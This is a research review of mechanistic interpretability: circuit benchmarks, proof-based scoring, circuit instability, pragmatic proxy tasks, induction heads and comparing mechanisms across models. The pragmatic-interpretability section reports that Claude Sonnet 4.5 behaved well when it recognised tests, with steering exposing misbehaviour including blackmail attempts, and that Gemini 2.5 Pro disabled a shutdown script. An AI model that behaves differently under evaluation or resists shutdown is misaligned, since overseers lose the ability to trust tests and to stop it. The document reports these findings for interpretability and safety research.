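Cₖ is the circuit containing a proportion k of the model's connections. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. Only CMD measures fit, because a circuit can score a higher CPR by giving the right answer a larger lead than the full model does. The best CPR for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small was 2.43, whereas a perfect copy of the model would score 1. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) criticize CPR for this in *Slaying the Hydra*. They also object that both measures give performance at 1–2%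 of the model's parts the same weight as performance at 50–51%, where nearly any method does well.

The CMD scores for Llama-3.1 show how much the fit depends on the task:

| Task | Random circuits | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Science, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Science, hard | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The best circuits are almost perfect on formulaic sentences and sums, but worse on science questions, which are closer to what people use models for. No method was best in every case. One entry had the best or joint best CMD on the indirect-object task in three of the four models, but it scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where an older and simpler method did better, scoring 0.09.

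Newer methods have improved on some of these results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) introduces a method that, compared with those in the original benchmark, had the best CMD on three of the five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported a method that accounts for backups by testing sets of heads together while holding some later heads at their normal values, so that those later heads cannot compensate. It beat another recent method on CMD. This approach helps in GPT-2 small, where ordinary scoring makes the Backup Name Movers look more important than the Name Movers, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14. When the researchers stop other heads from compensating, the Name Movers have the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60.

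MIB's other track tests claims about what a model represents. One such claim might be that when a model adds 27 and 15, a certain part of its activations stores the fact that it has to carry a one. The organizers replace that part with the corresponding part from a sum that needs no carrying. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. Averaged over layers, the best methods passed this test 54% of the time in Llama-3.1 and 33% in Gemma-2. They did much better at locating the answer to a multiple-choice question, passing 95% of the time in both models.

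The results were disappointing for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large learned list. In every case where the organizers tried both, selecting SAE features did worse on average than selecting the model's ordinary dimensions. Some of the highest scores came from flexible nonlinear methods, but Arad and colleagues warn that such methods can find variables the model does not contain.

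MIB tests methods on several models but scores each explanation within one model. The circuit track has eleven combinations of model and task, and a method does well by finding a good circuit in each, whether or not the circuits resemble each other. Someone can therefore want methods that work on many models without expecting any single explanation to cover many models.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

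Gross and colleagues use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a particular model's accuracy over all possible inputs. They assume that the parts the explanation leaves out reduce accuracy as much as possible, so they don't have to choose what to replace those parts with. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher bound, or both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi like the method because it assesses accuracy and simplicity together.

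Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers studied one model closely and found a simple algorithm, which they confirmed in the rest. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number one below it. Since it copies what it attends to into the output, it mostly copies the largest number.

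Someone with no explanation could prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million), but this takes around 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues reduced this to about 2²⁵, roughly four million times fewer, by treating the model's paths from input to output separately and using the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. This proof guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Proofs that used the whole explanation needed only about 2²¹ operations, but the best guaranteed 70.2%, and some guaranteed almost nothing.

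A short proof is not valuable by itself, since an empty proof is the shortest and guarantees nothing. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that were closer to the simplified picture the proof relied on. This is some evidence that the method measures faithfulness, although the relationship was loose.

When the researchers simplified several matrices separately and assumed the small errors would combine in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. That would be a serious obstacle in a large language model. Their networks had only one layer and no MLPs, and later work on networks that learn group operations also used very small models.

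The method also has some breadth. Each proof combines a general argument, valid for any weights in that model design, with a calculation on one model's weights. Gross and colleagues could therefore write an argument once and use it on all 151 seeds, while getting a separate guarantee for each model.

### How much current explanations recover

Sceptics complain that current explanations recover very little of what models can do. The indirect-object task, for example, tests an explanation on only one kind of sentence, which researchers chose. A harder test would replace randomly chosen parts of a model with what their explanations predict, then measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text.

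Even a high percentage on that test could be misleading, because most of the computing used to train a model goes into the last small improvements in its predictions. Suppose a model's loss, its average prediction error, is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing used in training. If replacing parts of the model with their explanations raises the loss by 10%, the altered model predicts only as well as one trained with about 15% of the computing. Sceptics say existing explanations usually do worse than this and leave a model no better than a far smaller one.

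The proofs partly support the complaint. Gross and colleagues had a thorough explanation of a one-layer network, and proofs based on all of it still lost about thirty percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. But their explanation had missed less than this worst-case result suggests. According to the explanation, the part of the attention that depends on the order of the numbers is unimportant, and when they set it to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. An explanation can fit a model's outputs extremely well on a narrow task, as it does for several tasks in MIB, but explaining a whole language model has barely started.

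### Whether a close fit is overfitting

Advocates of breadth can reply that an explanation that fits one network very closely may be overfitted, just as a curve drawn through every data point often predicts new points badly. The explanation might overfit the prompts researchers used to find it, or the network itself.

There is good evidence that circuits can overfit to the prompts used to find them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) made 100 variants of each dataset by randomly resampling its prompts, then ran the same circuit search on each variant. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56, the same as for two circuits of 100 connections that share 72. On average, the circuits gave a different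 answer from the model on 44% of inputs. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

The search settings also affect which circuit is found. In a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, Méloux and colleagues changed two settings of one method and got circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the same task. The circuits' outputs differed from the model's on 19% and 20% of inputs, so fit gives almost no basis for choosing between them, yet they shared only about three connections (an overlap of 0.086).

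Méloux and colleagues tested one family of fast search methods, and they accept that some of the instability may come from too little data. Their remedies don't require more models. They want researchers to report how much a circuit changes under resampling, and they tentatively suggest calling it stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamplings.

Overfitting an explanation to one network is less clearly a mistake than overfitting it to a set of prompts. If a backup head in one model keeps an unwanted behaviour going after engineers have removed the behaviour's main cause, an auditor of that model needs to know, even if no model trained from another seed has such a head. Someone making a general claim about language models should ignore the same head. The auditor still has to worry about new prompts, because users will type things no test set contains. Gross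 and colleagues' proofs cover every possible input, but only for networks with a single layer.

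## The case for judging an explanation by its use

An auditor examines a model to find out whether it will misbehave. An account of the model's circuits is worth having only if it helps the auditor do that, however faithful it is and however many other models it covers. Some researchers therefore value faithfulness and breadth only for what they let people predict, detect or fix.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, a sceptic says a line of work should have either a task at which it measurably improves or a clear argument that it will be useful one day. The sceptic would support methods that can't yet compete with their rivals, as governments support young industries, but wants the methods compared eventually. A more optimistic participant agrees that the field's explanations were not yet useful outside it, but thinks explaining an important part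 of a behaviour may be enough.

### Proxy tasks

In 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind adopted a standard of this kind for their own team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, they explain why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Since nobody can study such systems yet, they choose a goal, called a North Star, that would help with future models, then a proxy task they can measure on a current model. A proxy is good if success on it would convince them that they were closer to the North Star.

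Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by comparing the model's activations on two prompts. According to Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of direction, one prompt was along the lines of "you're in a test" and the other "you are talking to a real user". The difference between the two sets of activations is called a steering vector, v, and the team subtracted it while the model took the tests again:

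h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's normal activation and α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Despite years of work on sparse autoencoders, their vectors did no better than this one.

That result needs care, because the subtraction might have made the model behave worse without changing whether it believed it was being tested. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Lindsey's team found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, so its silence about tests proves little. The project also began without a proxy task, when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey considers objective tasks helpful mainly as a final check.

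A steering vector is also not a mechanistic account, since it doesn't identify the parts that compute the model's suspicion or the parts that act on it. The example shows that people can do something useful with very little explanation, but it gives no way to rank explanations. That requires a task that tests understanding, such as one where researchers train a hidden goal into a model and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it.

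In another project, researchers suspected that models trained to reason at length outperform their base models largely because they backtrack at the right times. The base model, which lacks that training, can also backtrack but times it badly. The researchers had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is good evidence for the explanation and does not depend on a faithfulness score.

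An explanation can be useful without describing any of a model's internal parts. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority. After that, the model always complied.

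The team dislikes other measures because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 working on. It scored them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower, non-zero error meant. The researchers learned more by testing a prediction about probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. They expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly wrong. Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders work well when researchers don't know what they are looking for but do worse than simpler methods when they do, which a reconstruction score could not have shown.

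The team has continued in this direction, developing probes for monitoring Gemini and tracing many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

### Studying whole patterns instead of parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott also want results, but they think reverse-engineering has a deeper problem. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare a large model to the weather or a brain, where huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that no single component explains. Meteorologists, for example, do not track individual molecules. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, yet researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They argue that if a paragraph could explain the model, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A short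 explanation also has to leave out rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

They prefer representation engineering, which identifies meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack.

Nanda's team has a less sweeping complaint about ambitious reverse-engineering than Hendrycks and Hiscott, who advise people to plan as if it will fail. The team calls it one bet among several, can't rule out that it will work, and would welcome a complicated method that beat the simple ones on an important task. Hendrycks and Hiscott also prefer a particular level of description, whereas Nanda's team will use whatever works, including a model's written reasoning.

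The argument about size is persuasive against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but much weaker against explaining one behaviour, such as choosing a name in a sentence. It also applies to their own method, because a single pattern that stands for honesty is a drastic summary too and should miss rare cases.

Some of their evidence about the field's record is less relevant because it concerns saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an input and don't describe circuits. A more relevant case is DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. An explanation that fails on a new format is too narrow to be much use, so in this case a useful explanation would also have to be broader.

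### When success on a proxy carries over

Anyone who measures progress with proxy tasks has to worry about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimize for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches models admitting in writing that they should lie. It would score very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team tells researchers to keep looking for ways their proxies could mislead them. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, still sees this as a risk throughout the approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the harsher claim that researchers can't pursue both understanding and a score, because the score becomes their goal.

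Joshi and colleagues' more precise objection is that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. They use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart. Similarly, a magnetized iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, so nobody can tell them apart without a magnet.

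The Sonnet result, in which subtracting the vector led to more misbehaviour, has two possible explanations. The vector might represent the model's suspicion that it is being tested, or a general tendency to behave well. Researchers could test this by subtracting it on prompts that the model already takes to be real. If the vector represents suspicion, little should change, but if it represents a tendency to behave well, the model should behave worse. Anyone hoping to use the method on the next model needs to know which explanation is right.

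Reconstruction scores have the same weakness. An autoencoder converts an activation x into features r(x), then converts these back into an activation q(r(x)). For any reversible way a of mixing the features,

‖x − q(r(x))‖² = ‖x − (q∘a)(a⁻¹(r(x)))‖²

An autoencoder with one feature for speech and another for music has exactly the same error as one whose two features each blend speech and music. Training also penalizes having many features active, which rules out some blends but does not guarantee a single answer. Joshi and colleagues would look for assumptions or more varied data that leave only one answer.

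How far researchers need to narrow the possibilities depends on what they want to do. A simple classifier can separate speech from music even if the features are linear blends. To steer a model, researchers may only need the set of directions in which a concept lies, but to edit one piece of knowledge they need to isolate that piece. A pragmatist can therefore use a precise account of the equivalence class to judge when an explanation is good enough.

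### The causal ladder and transportability

Joshi and colleagues classify claims with a ladder from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation. Each rung needs stronger evidence than the one below. They illustrate the top rung with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the same example can illustrate the lower rungs.

| Rung | Question | Evidence |
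|---|---|---|
| Association | Can someone read the city off the activations at layer 5? | A probe predicts the city from recorded activations |
| Intervention | Does changing layer 5 change the model's answers? | Across many prompts, swapping in activations from other landmarks changes the cities it names |
| Counterfactual | On this run, would it have said "Rome" if layer 5 had held its activations for "The Colosseum is in"? | The swap, together with a causal model of what stays fixed |

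A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. If a swap succeeds, layer 5 can change the answer, though other routes might lead to the same answer.

The top rung, which concerns counterfactuals, is harder to apply to networks than to people. An experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one layer changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues say that without a causal model of how the variables interact, the rerun is still only an intervention, even though it seems to answer the counterfactual question directly. They list as an open question when interventions and counterfactuals give the same result in transformers.

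Evidence from any rung can fail in new conditions, which is the problem of transportability. In a simple case, the old and new populations differ only in how common each type of prompt is, and researchers can correct for that:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here do(x) is the intervention, y is the result, z is the type of prompt, and the asterisk marks the new population. Suppose a steering vector works on 90% of short questions and 20% of long tasks. If short questions make up 90% of the test prompts, it works 83% of the time in testing. If they make up 30% of what users send, it works only 41% of the time for them.

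This calculation assumes the vector works equally well within each type in both populations. That may be reasonable for new users of the same model, but researchers don't know whether it holds for a new model. Joshi and colleagues point to steering vectors that behave unpredictably on unfamiliar data and edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question. They believe causal analysis could predict such failures, but acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether it can do so in advance.

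### How often papers claim too much

They also ran a pilot survey of how often papers word their claims more strongly than their methods support. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, dated 2021 to 2026. It then assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording. For example, "encodes" counted as a counterfactual claim. In 53.5% of the 185 claims with a valid score (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%), the wording was on a higher rung than the method, usually by one rung.

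Seven language models then rated the same claims with fixed instructions. Their figures ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large, and Opus 4.5 now gave 41.9%. The raters' agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The survey is therefore evidence that strong wording is common, but it doesn't establish a particular percentage.

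The scoring was also strict. It treated "may encode" as "encodes". The survey put "encodes" on the top rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts it on the bottom one. They stress that they measured how readers could interpret a claim, and that a high figure does not mean the findings are wrong.

One comparison favours the pragmatists. The average rate was 64% in 16 papers that looked for circuits and 35% in seven applied papers, though seven papers are too few to establish much. People who only report whether a tool works have less reason to make claims about how the model works. Joshi and colleagues single out the paper on Gemini's probes, which Nanda co-wrote, for its careful wording.

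### Tools for many models and answers about one

Pragmatists largely agree with advocates of breadth that tools should work on many models. A method that works on only one of today's models is little help with future ones, so Google DeepMind thinks most useful results in the field are about methods. Its researchers once used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. They value this more as evidence that the method can uncover something unexpected than for what it taught them about one model's false statements. A tool can work on many models even if no explanation covers many. For example, researchers could use the same pair of prompts on every new model and get a different steering vector each time.

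In an audit, however, pragmatists need an explanation to fit the specific case. If a model puts a serious security flaw into important code, Nanda wants a rigorous account of what happened and why, since the model may simply have been confused. That account can leave most of the model unexplained, but it has to be true of this model on this occasion.

The field's textbook example, Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small, does poorly by this standard. Google DeepMind leaves GPT-2 small off its list of promising settings because researchers who study such models can easily end up explaining quirks that don't generalize. For these pragmatists, a higher faithfulness score or finding the circuit in more seeds would add little to its value unless it also helped someone do something with a model that people use.

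## When two models count as having the same mechanism

To say that a second seed contains the same circuit as the first, researchers need a way to match the parts of the two models. Head numbers don't help because they are arbitrary within a layer. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small can go in any of about 479 million orders, and the model will give exactly the same outputs as long as each head's weights move with it.

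Trott proposes five other ways to match parts, which he calls axes of correspondence. He got the idea from neurophysiologists, who face a similar problem because no two animals have identical neurons. They group cells by the genes they express, what they seem to do, when they are active and which other cells they connect to. His main example from language models is the induction head, a kind of attention head found in models of many sizes.

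### What an induction head does

Suppose "Ana Petrova" appears early in a text and "Ana" appears again later. An induction head at the second "Ana" attends to "Petrova", the token that followed the first "Ana", and raises its logit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so the head is not looking up memorized common phrases.

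The simplest version needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Petrova" also records that "Ana" came just before it. At the second "Ana", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "Petrova", to the output. The induction head depends on the previous-token head's output, so a model with only one layer cannot do this. In the indirect-object circuit, the induction heads do the same matching, but later heads use the result to locate the repeated name.

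### Trott's five axes

| Axis | What the two models have to share | Applied to induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job | A head in each model raises the logit of B after [A][B] … [A] |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the parts form | The heads form early in both, after a few billion tokens |
| Positional | The same layer, or the same relative depth | The heads sit at a similar fraction of the way through each model |
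| Relational | Connections to other parts | Each head reads what a previous-token head wrote in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | The geometry of the weights or activations | The heads' weights fall in a similar region, or have the same structure |

Trott thinks induction heads do well on the first four. He makes no claim about the fifth, but researchers can approach it in small models without MLPs. They can multiply a head's weights into one matrix that shows how attending to each token affects the logit of every token. Positive eigenvalues are a sign of copying, because a matrix tends to have them if it mostly raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to. Olsson and colleagues did not rely on this kind of analysis because, they say, it is much more complicated in large models with MLPs.

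Two models can match on one axis and differ on another. In his experiment, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds of each size. The heads formed at about the same time in nearly every case, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. These seeds share a mechanism if the criterion is timing, but not if the heads must be in the same layer.

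Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. Two heads could attend to the same token and copy different information from it.

### One name for several mechanisms

Matching by function is harder than it sounds because someone has to define the function. Olsson and colleagues gave models a sequence of random tokens, repeated it, and called a head an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the previous time and its output raised that token's logit. Random tokens are a good choice because the model can't predict them from ordinary patterns of language, such as which words tend to follow which.

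This definition describes what a head does on one kind of text, but not how. Variengien complains in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that people often cite the definition as if it established the two-head mechanism in large models. A head could pass the same tests by matching two or three earlier tokens instead of one, or by calculating with positions. Two of the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, 9.6 and 9.9, score in the top 10% of heads on both tests, and so do two of the Induction Heads, 5.5 and 6.9. These heads have different jobs in the indirect-object circuit, so a researcher who matched heads across models with the random-token tests could easily pair one model's Name Mover with another's Induction Head.

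Heads with the same label can differ even within one model. Saanum (2025) studied what induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B do when a token has occurred several times, followed by a different token each time. Some heads favour the token that followed the most recent occurrence, some favour the one that followed the first, and some depend on what came before the repeated token.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found induction heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those in early layers often match identical tokens, and those in middle layers match more loosely. One of the looser heads works on rhyme. When a poem reaches "gleam", this head attends to the line break that followed "dream" a line or so earlier, which makes another line break more likely. The paper traced both the matching and the copying. The head copies as an ordinary induction head does, but it matches an "ee" sound at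 the end of a line instead of a particular token.

Whether the rhyming head and the head that completes "Ana Petrova" have the same mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. Both find an earlier place that matches the current one and copy what came next, but only the "Ana Petrova" head requires the match to be the same token.

Luger and colleagues also warn against judging a head by one task. They re-examined a head that earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text. The head also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and joins up the pieces of long words. Another model might have a head that measures line width but does neither, and the two heads would still match on the task that researchers happened to study first.

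### Comparing models without explaining them

All of this assumes someone has already worked out what the parts do in both models. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models share a mechanism without identifying it.

A network implements an account if the account correctly describes how the network works. Two accounts are equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. This definition deals sensibly with differences of wording. "Discard the repeated name" and "keep the name that occurs once" sound different, but they are the same account if no network could do one without doing the other.

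Real accounts will rarely match perfectly, so Sun and Toneva also define a distance between them. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of networks that implement the two accounts, the distance is

D(S₁, S₂) = max( sup_{F∈S₁} inf_{G∈S₂} d(F, G), sup_{G∈S₂} inf_{F∈S₁} d(F, G) )

where d(F, G) measures how differently two networks compute. In words, take each network in one set, find its nearest neighbour in the other set, and report the largest gap. A distance of zero means that every network in either set has a counterpart, at least arbitrarily close to it, in the other.

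Nobody can list every network that implements an account, so an algorithm called Congruity estimates equivalence by comparing two models over n rounds. Each round goes as follows.

1. Make two variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task. Since those parts were idle, every variant should still have its parent's mechanism.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
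3. Measure the distance between two sets of activations by how badly a linear map reproduces one from the other, using whichever direction gives the larger error.
4. Add a point if the first model's two variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second model. Then make the same comparison starting from the second model.

Each round adds zero, one or two points. If s is the total, the score is

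congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models share a mechanism, their variants should be interchangeable. A variant of the first model is then equally likely to be closer to its own sibling or to a variant of the second model, so a round adds one point on average. If the mechanisms differ, siblings should always be closer and every round should add two points. With ten rounds, a total of 10 gives 1 − |1 − 1| = 1, a total of 14 gives 1 − |1.4 − 1| = 0.6, and a total of 20 gives 1 − |2 − 1| = 0.

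Because the formula uses only the total, it can give a perfect score to two models whose variants are obviously different. Suppose the first model's variants are nearly identical, while the second model's are scattered widely around them. Over ten rounds, the first model's variants are always closer to each other than to the second model's, which adds ten points. The second model's variants are always further from each other than from the first model's, which adds none. The total is 10, so the score is a perfect 1. Reporting the two comparisons separately would reveal the difference.

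### How well Congruity works

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose algorithms they had chosen. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of those then checks that odd and even numbers alternate, which happens in the sorted list only if no number repeats. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are equal.

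Each of six programs was turned into a transformer, and 100 variants of each transformer were produced, with two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer. All 600 models were right at least 96% of the time, so the programs could not be told apart by accuracy. They could be told apart by congruity, which was high between models running the same program, averaged 0.43 across the four sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting programs and the other two.

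The second test used GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had reported one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythias. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside its circuit with outputs from a sentence with the names swapped. Scores averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, compared with 0.13 between families. Two pairs from different families scored unusually high, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but they suggest that the models' Name Movers may represent names in similar ways.

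The scores within families are impressive, since the Pythia models differ greatly in size. The low score between families is harder to interpret. GPT-2 and Pythia learned from different text and handle word order differently, and either difference could make their activations less alike even if both models found the indirect object in the same way. A better test would compare two models from the same family that are known to use different mechanisms.

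Making the variants can also change the mechanism they are supposed to preserve. Sun and Toneva point out that their method requires only a list of parts that researchers can remove one at a time without affecting the task, not a complete circuit. But GPT-2 small has backups for its Name Movers, so a search that relied on ablation could wrongly list the Name Movers as idle, and altering them would change the mechanism.

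The researchers also used the method to compare two tasks in GPT-2, predicting ordinary text and naming parts of speech. In the second task, the prompt gives examples such as "tree:noun" and "run:verb" and the model has to continue the pattern. The score averaged 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or a full stop, which the researchers had expected to depend mostly on grammar, but was no different for articles and prepositions.

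Scores like 0.43 and 0.48 are informative, but counting models requires a yes-or-no answer. The average score among the sorting programs would count as a match with a cut-off of 0.4 but not 0.5, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either cut-off.

### One network, thousands of accounts

So far this report has assumed that each model has one mechanism, which researchers either know or don't. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's tests single out one explanation even for one network. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine it uniquely. In the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, explanations were not identifiable.

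The main example is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

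One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", but AND if the threshold is 1.5. Interpretations of later neurons then have to fit the one the researcher chose, and the possibilities multiply from layer to layer.

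Starting from the algorithm did not help. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of computing XOR:

A XOR B = (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

A XOR B = (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The first algorithm works out whether at least one of the inputs, A and B, is on and whether both are. The second works out whether only A is on and whether only B is. The researchers searched for groups of neurons that could represent these intermediate values. To test a group, they replaced its activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

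Raising the required faithfulness would not remove any of these explanations, because they all have perfect scores already. Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one place where an algorithm fitted.

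This is a serious problem for any measure of breadth. Suppose ten networks compute XOR and both algorithms pass in all ten. Each account then has a breadth of ten, although the two describe different steps. Two researchers could also follow the field's standards without error and disagree about whether the networks share a mechanism. One who always looks for the first algorithm will report that they do. Another who stops at the first good fit in each network might find the first algorithm in five and the second in the other five, and report that they don't.

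Nobody knows whether large models are less ambiguous than small ones. They might be, because a language model has far more inputs and tasks than an XOR network, which has only four basic inputs to get right and so gives an explanation few chances to fail. The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it had less spare capacity for each. But a language model is also far larger, which could allow more explanations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

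They also consider whether having several explanations matters. A pragmatist can use any explanation that works, much as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points. Having several explanations is a bigger problem for someone who wants to count mechanisms, because they need to know whether two explanations describe one mechanism or two.

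Sun and Toneva's definition compares whole sets of implementations, partly so that they don't have to pick one circuit from each network and hope that the circuits correspond. They still have to decide which changes to a network leave its mechanism intact, and that decision determines how detailed the comparison is.

### Vaguer accounts cover more models

The effect of detail is easy to see in the 600 models that detect permutations, because their algorithms are known. Here are three descriptions of a model that runs the program with the odd-and-even check.

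| Account | Models covered |
|---|---|
| It checks whether the list contains every number exactly once | 600 |
| It sorts the list, then checks the sorted list | 400 |
| It sorts the list, then checks that odd and even numbers alternate | 100 |

All three descriptions are true of the model. The first covers six times as many models as the third, but only because it leaves out everything that happens between input and output, so it doesn't predict what an ablation would do. The second predicts that the model will fail if the sorting is disabled. The third also predicts that it will fail if the information about which numbers are odd is scrambled. An even more exact account, listing every weight, would cover only one model.

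Sun and Toneva prove that researchers must choose a level of detail before asking whether two mechanisms are the same. If any level is allowed, any two models that give the same outputs on a task share an account that lists only the input and the output, so "same mechanism" would mean no more than "same behaviour". By the same argument, a single network's mechanism is ambiguous. Someone could build a network that runs two different algorithms side by side and averages their answers, and each algorithm would correctly describe part of it.

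They measure the vagueness of an account by how different two networks can be while both implement it, and call this interpretive compression, κ. It appears in their main guarantee, which, with several smaller error terms grouped together as e, is

D(S₁, S₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + e

Here d_repr is the distance between the two models' activations. When both accounts are exact, the κ terms are small, and models with similar activations must have similar accounts. The κ terms are large for vague accounts, which are the ones that cover the most models. Even two models with identical activations could then have very different accounts, so comparing activations gives little assurance that the accounts are similar.

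So a count of models means little unless it comes with a level of detail, and two counts are comparable only at similar levels. Kitcher addresses the same weakness by requiring that patterns of argument be hard to fill. One could at least require every account of a circuit to predict the results of the same set of ablations, a test that the first description in the table would fail.

### Lobsters with the same rhythm

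Biologists have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A small group of neurons in the lobster produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron repeatedly fire in turn to move part of the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified circuit of three neurons and seven synapses. They ran every combination of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

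About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. A stricter test required 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to fall within the ranges recorded in 99 lobsters. It was passed by 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of all the circuits. Many of these had little in common beyond their wiring. In one pair with very similar rhythms, the synaptic and membrane properties that the researchers compared all differed by at least a factor of three.

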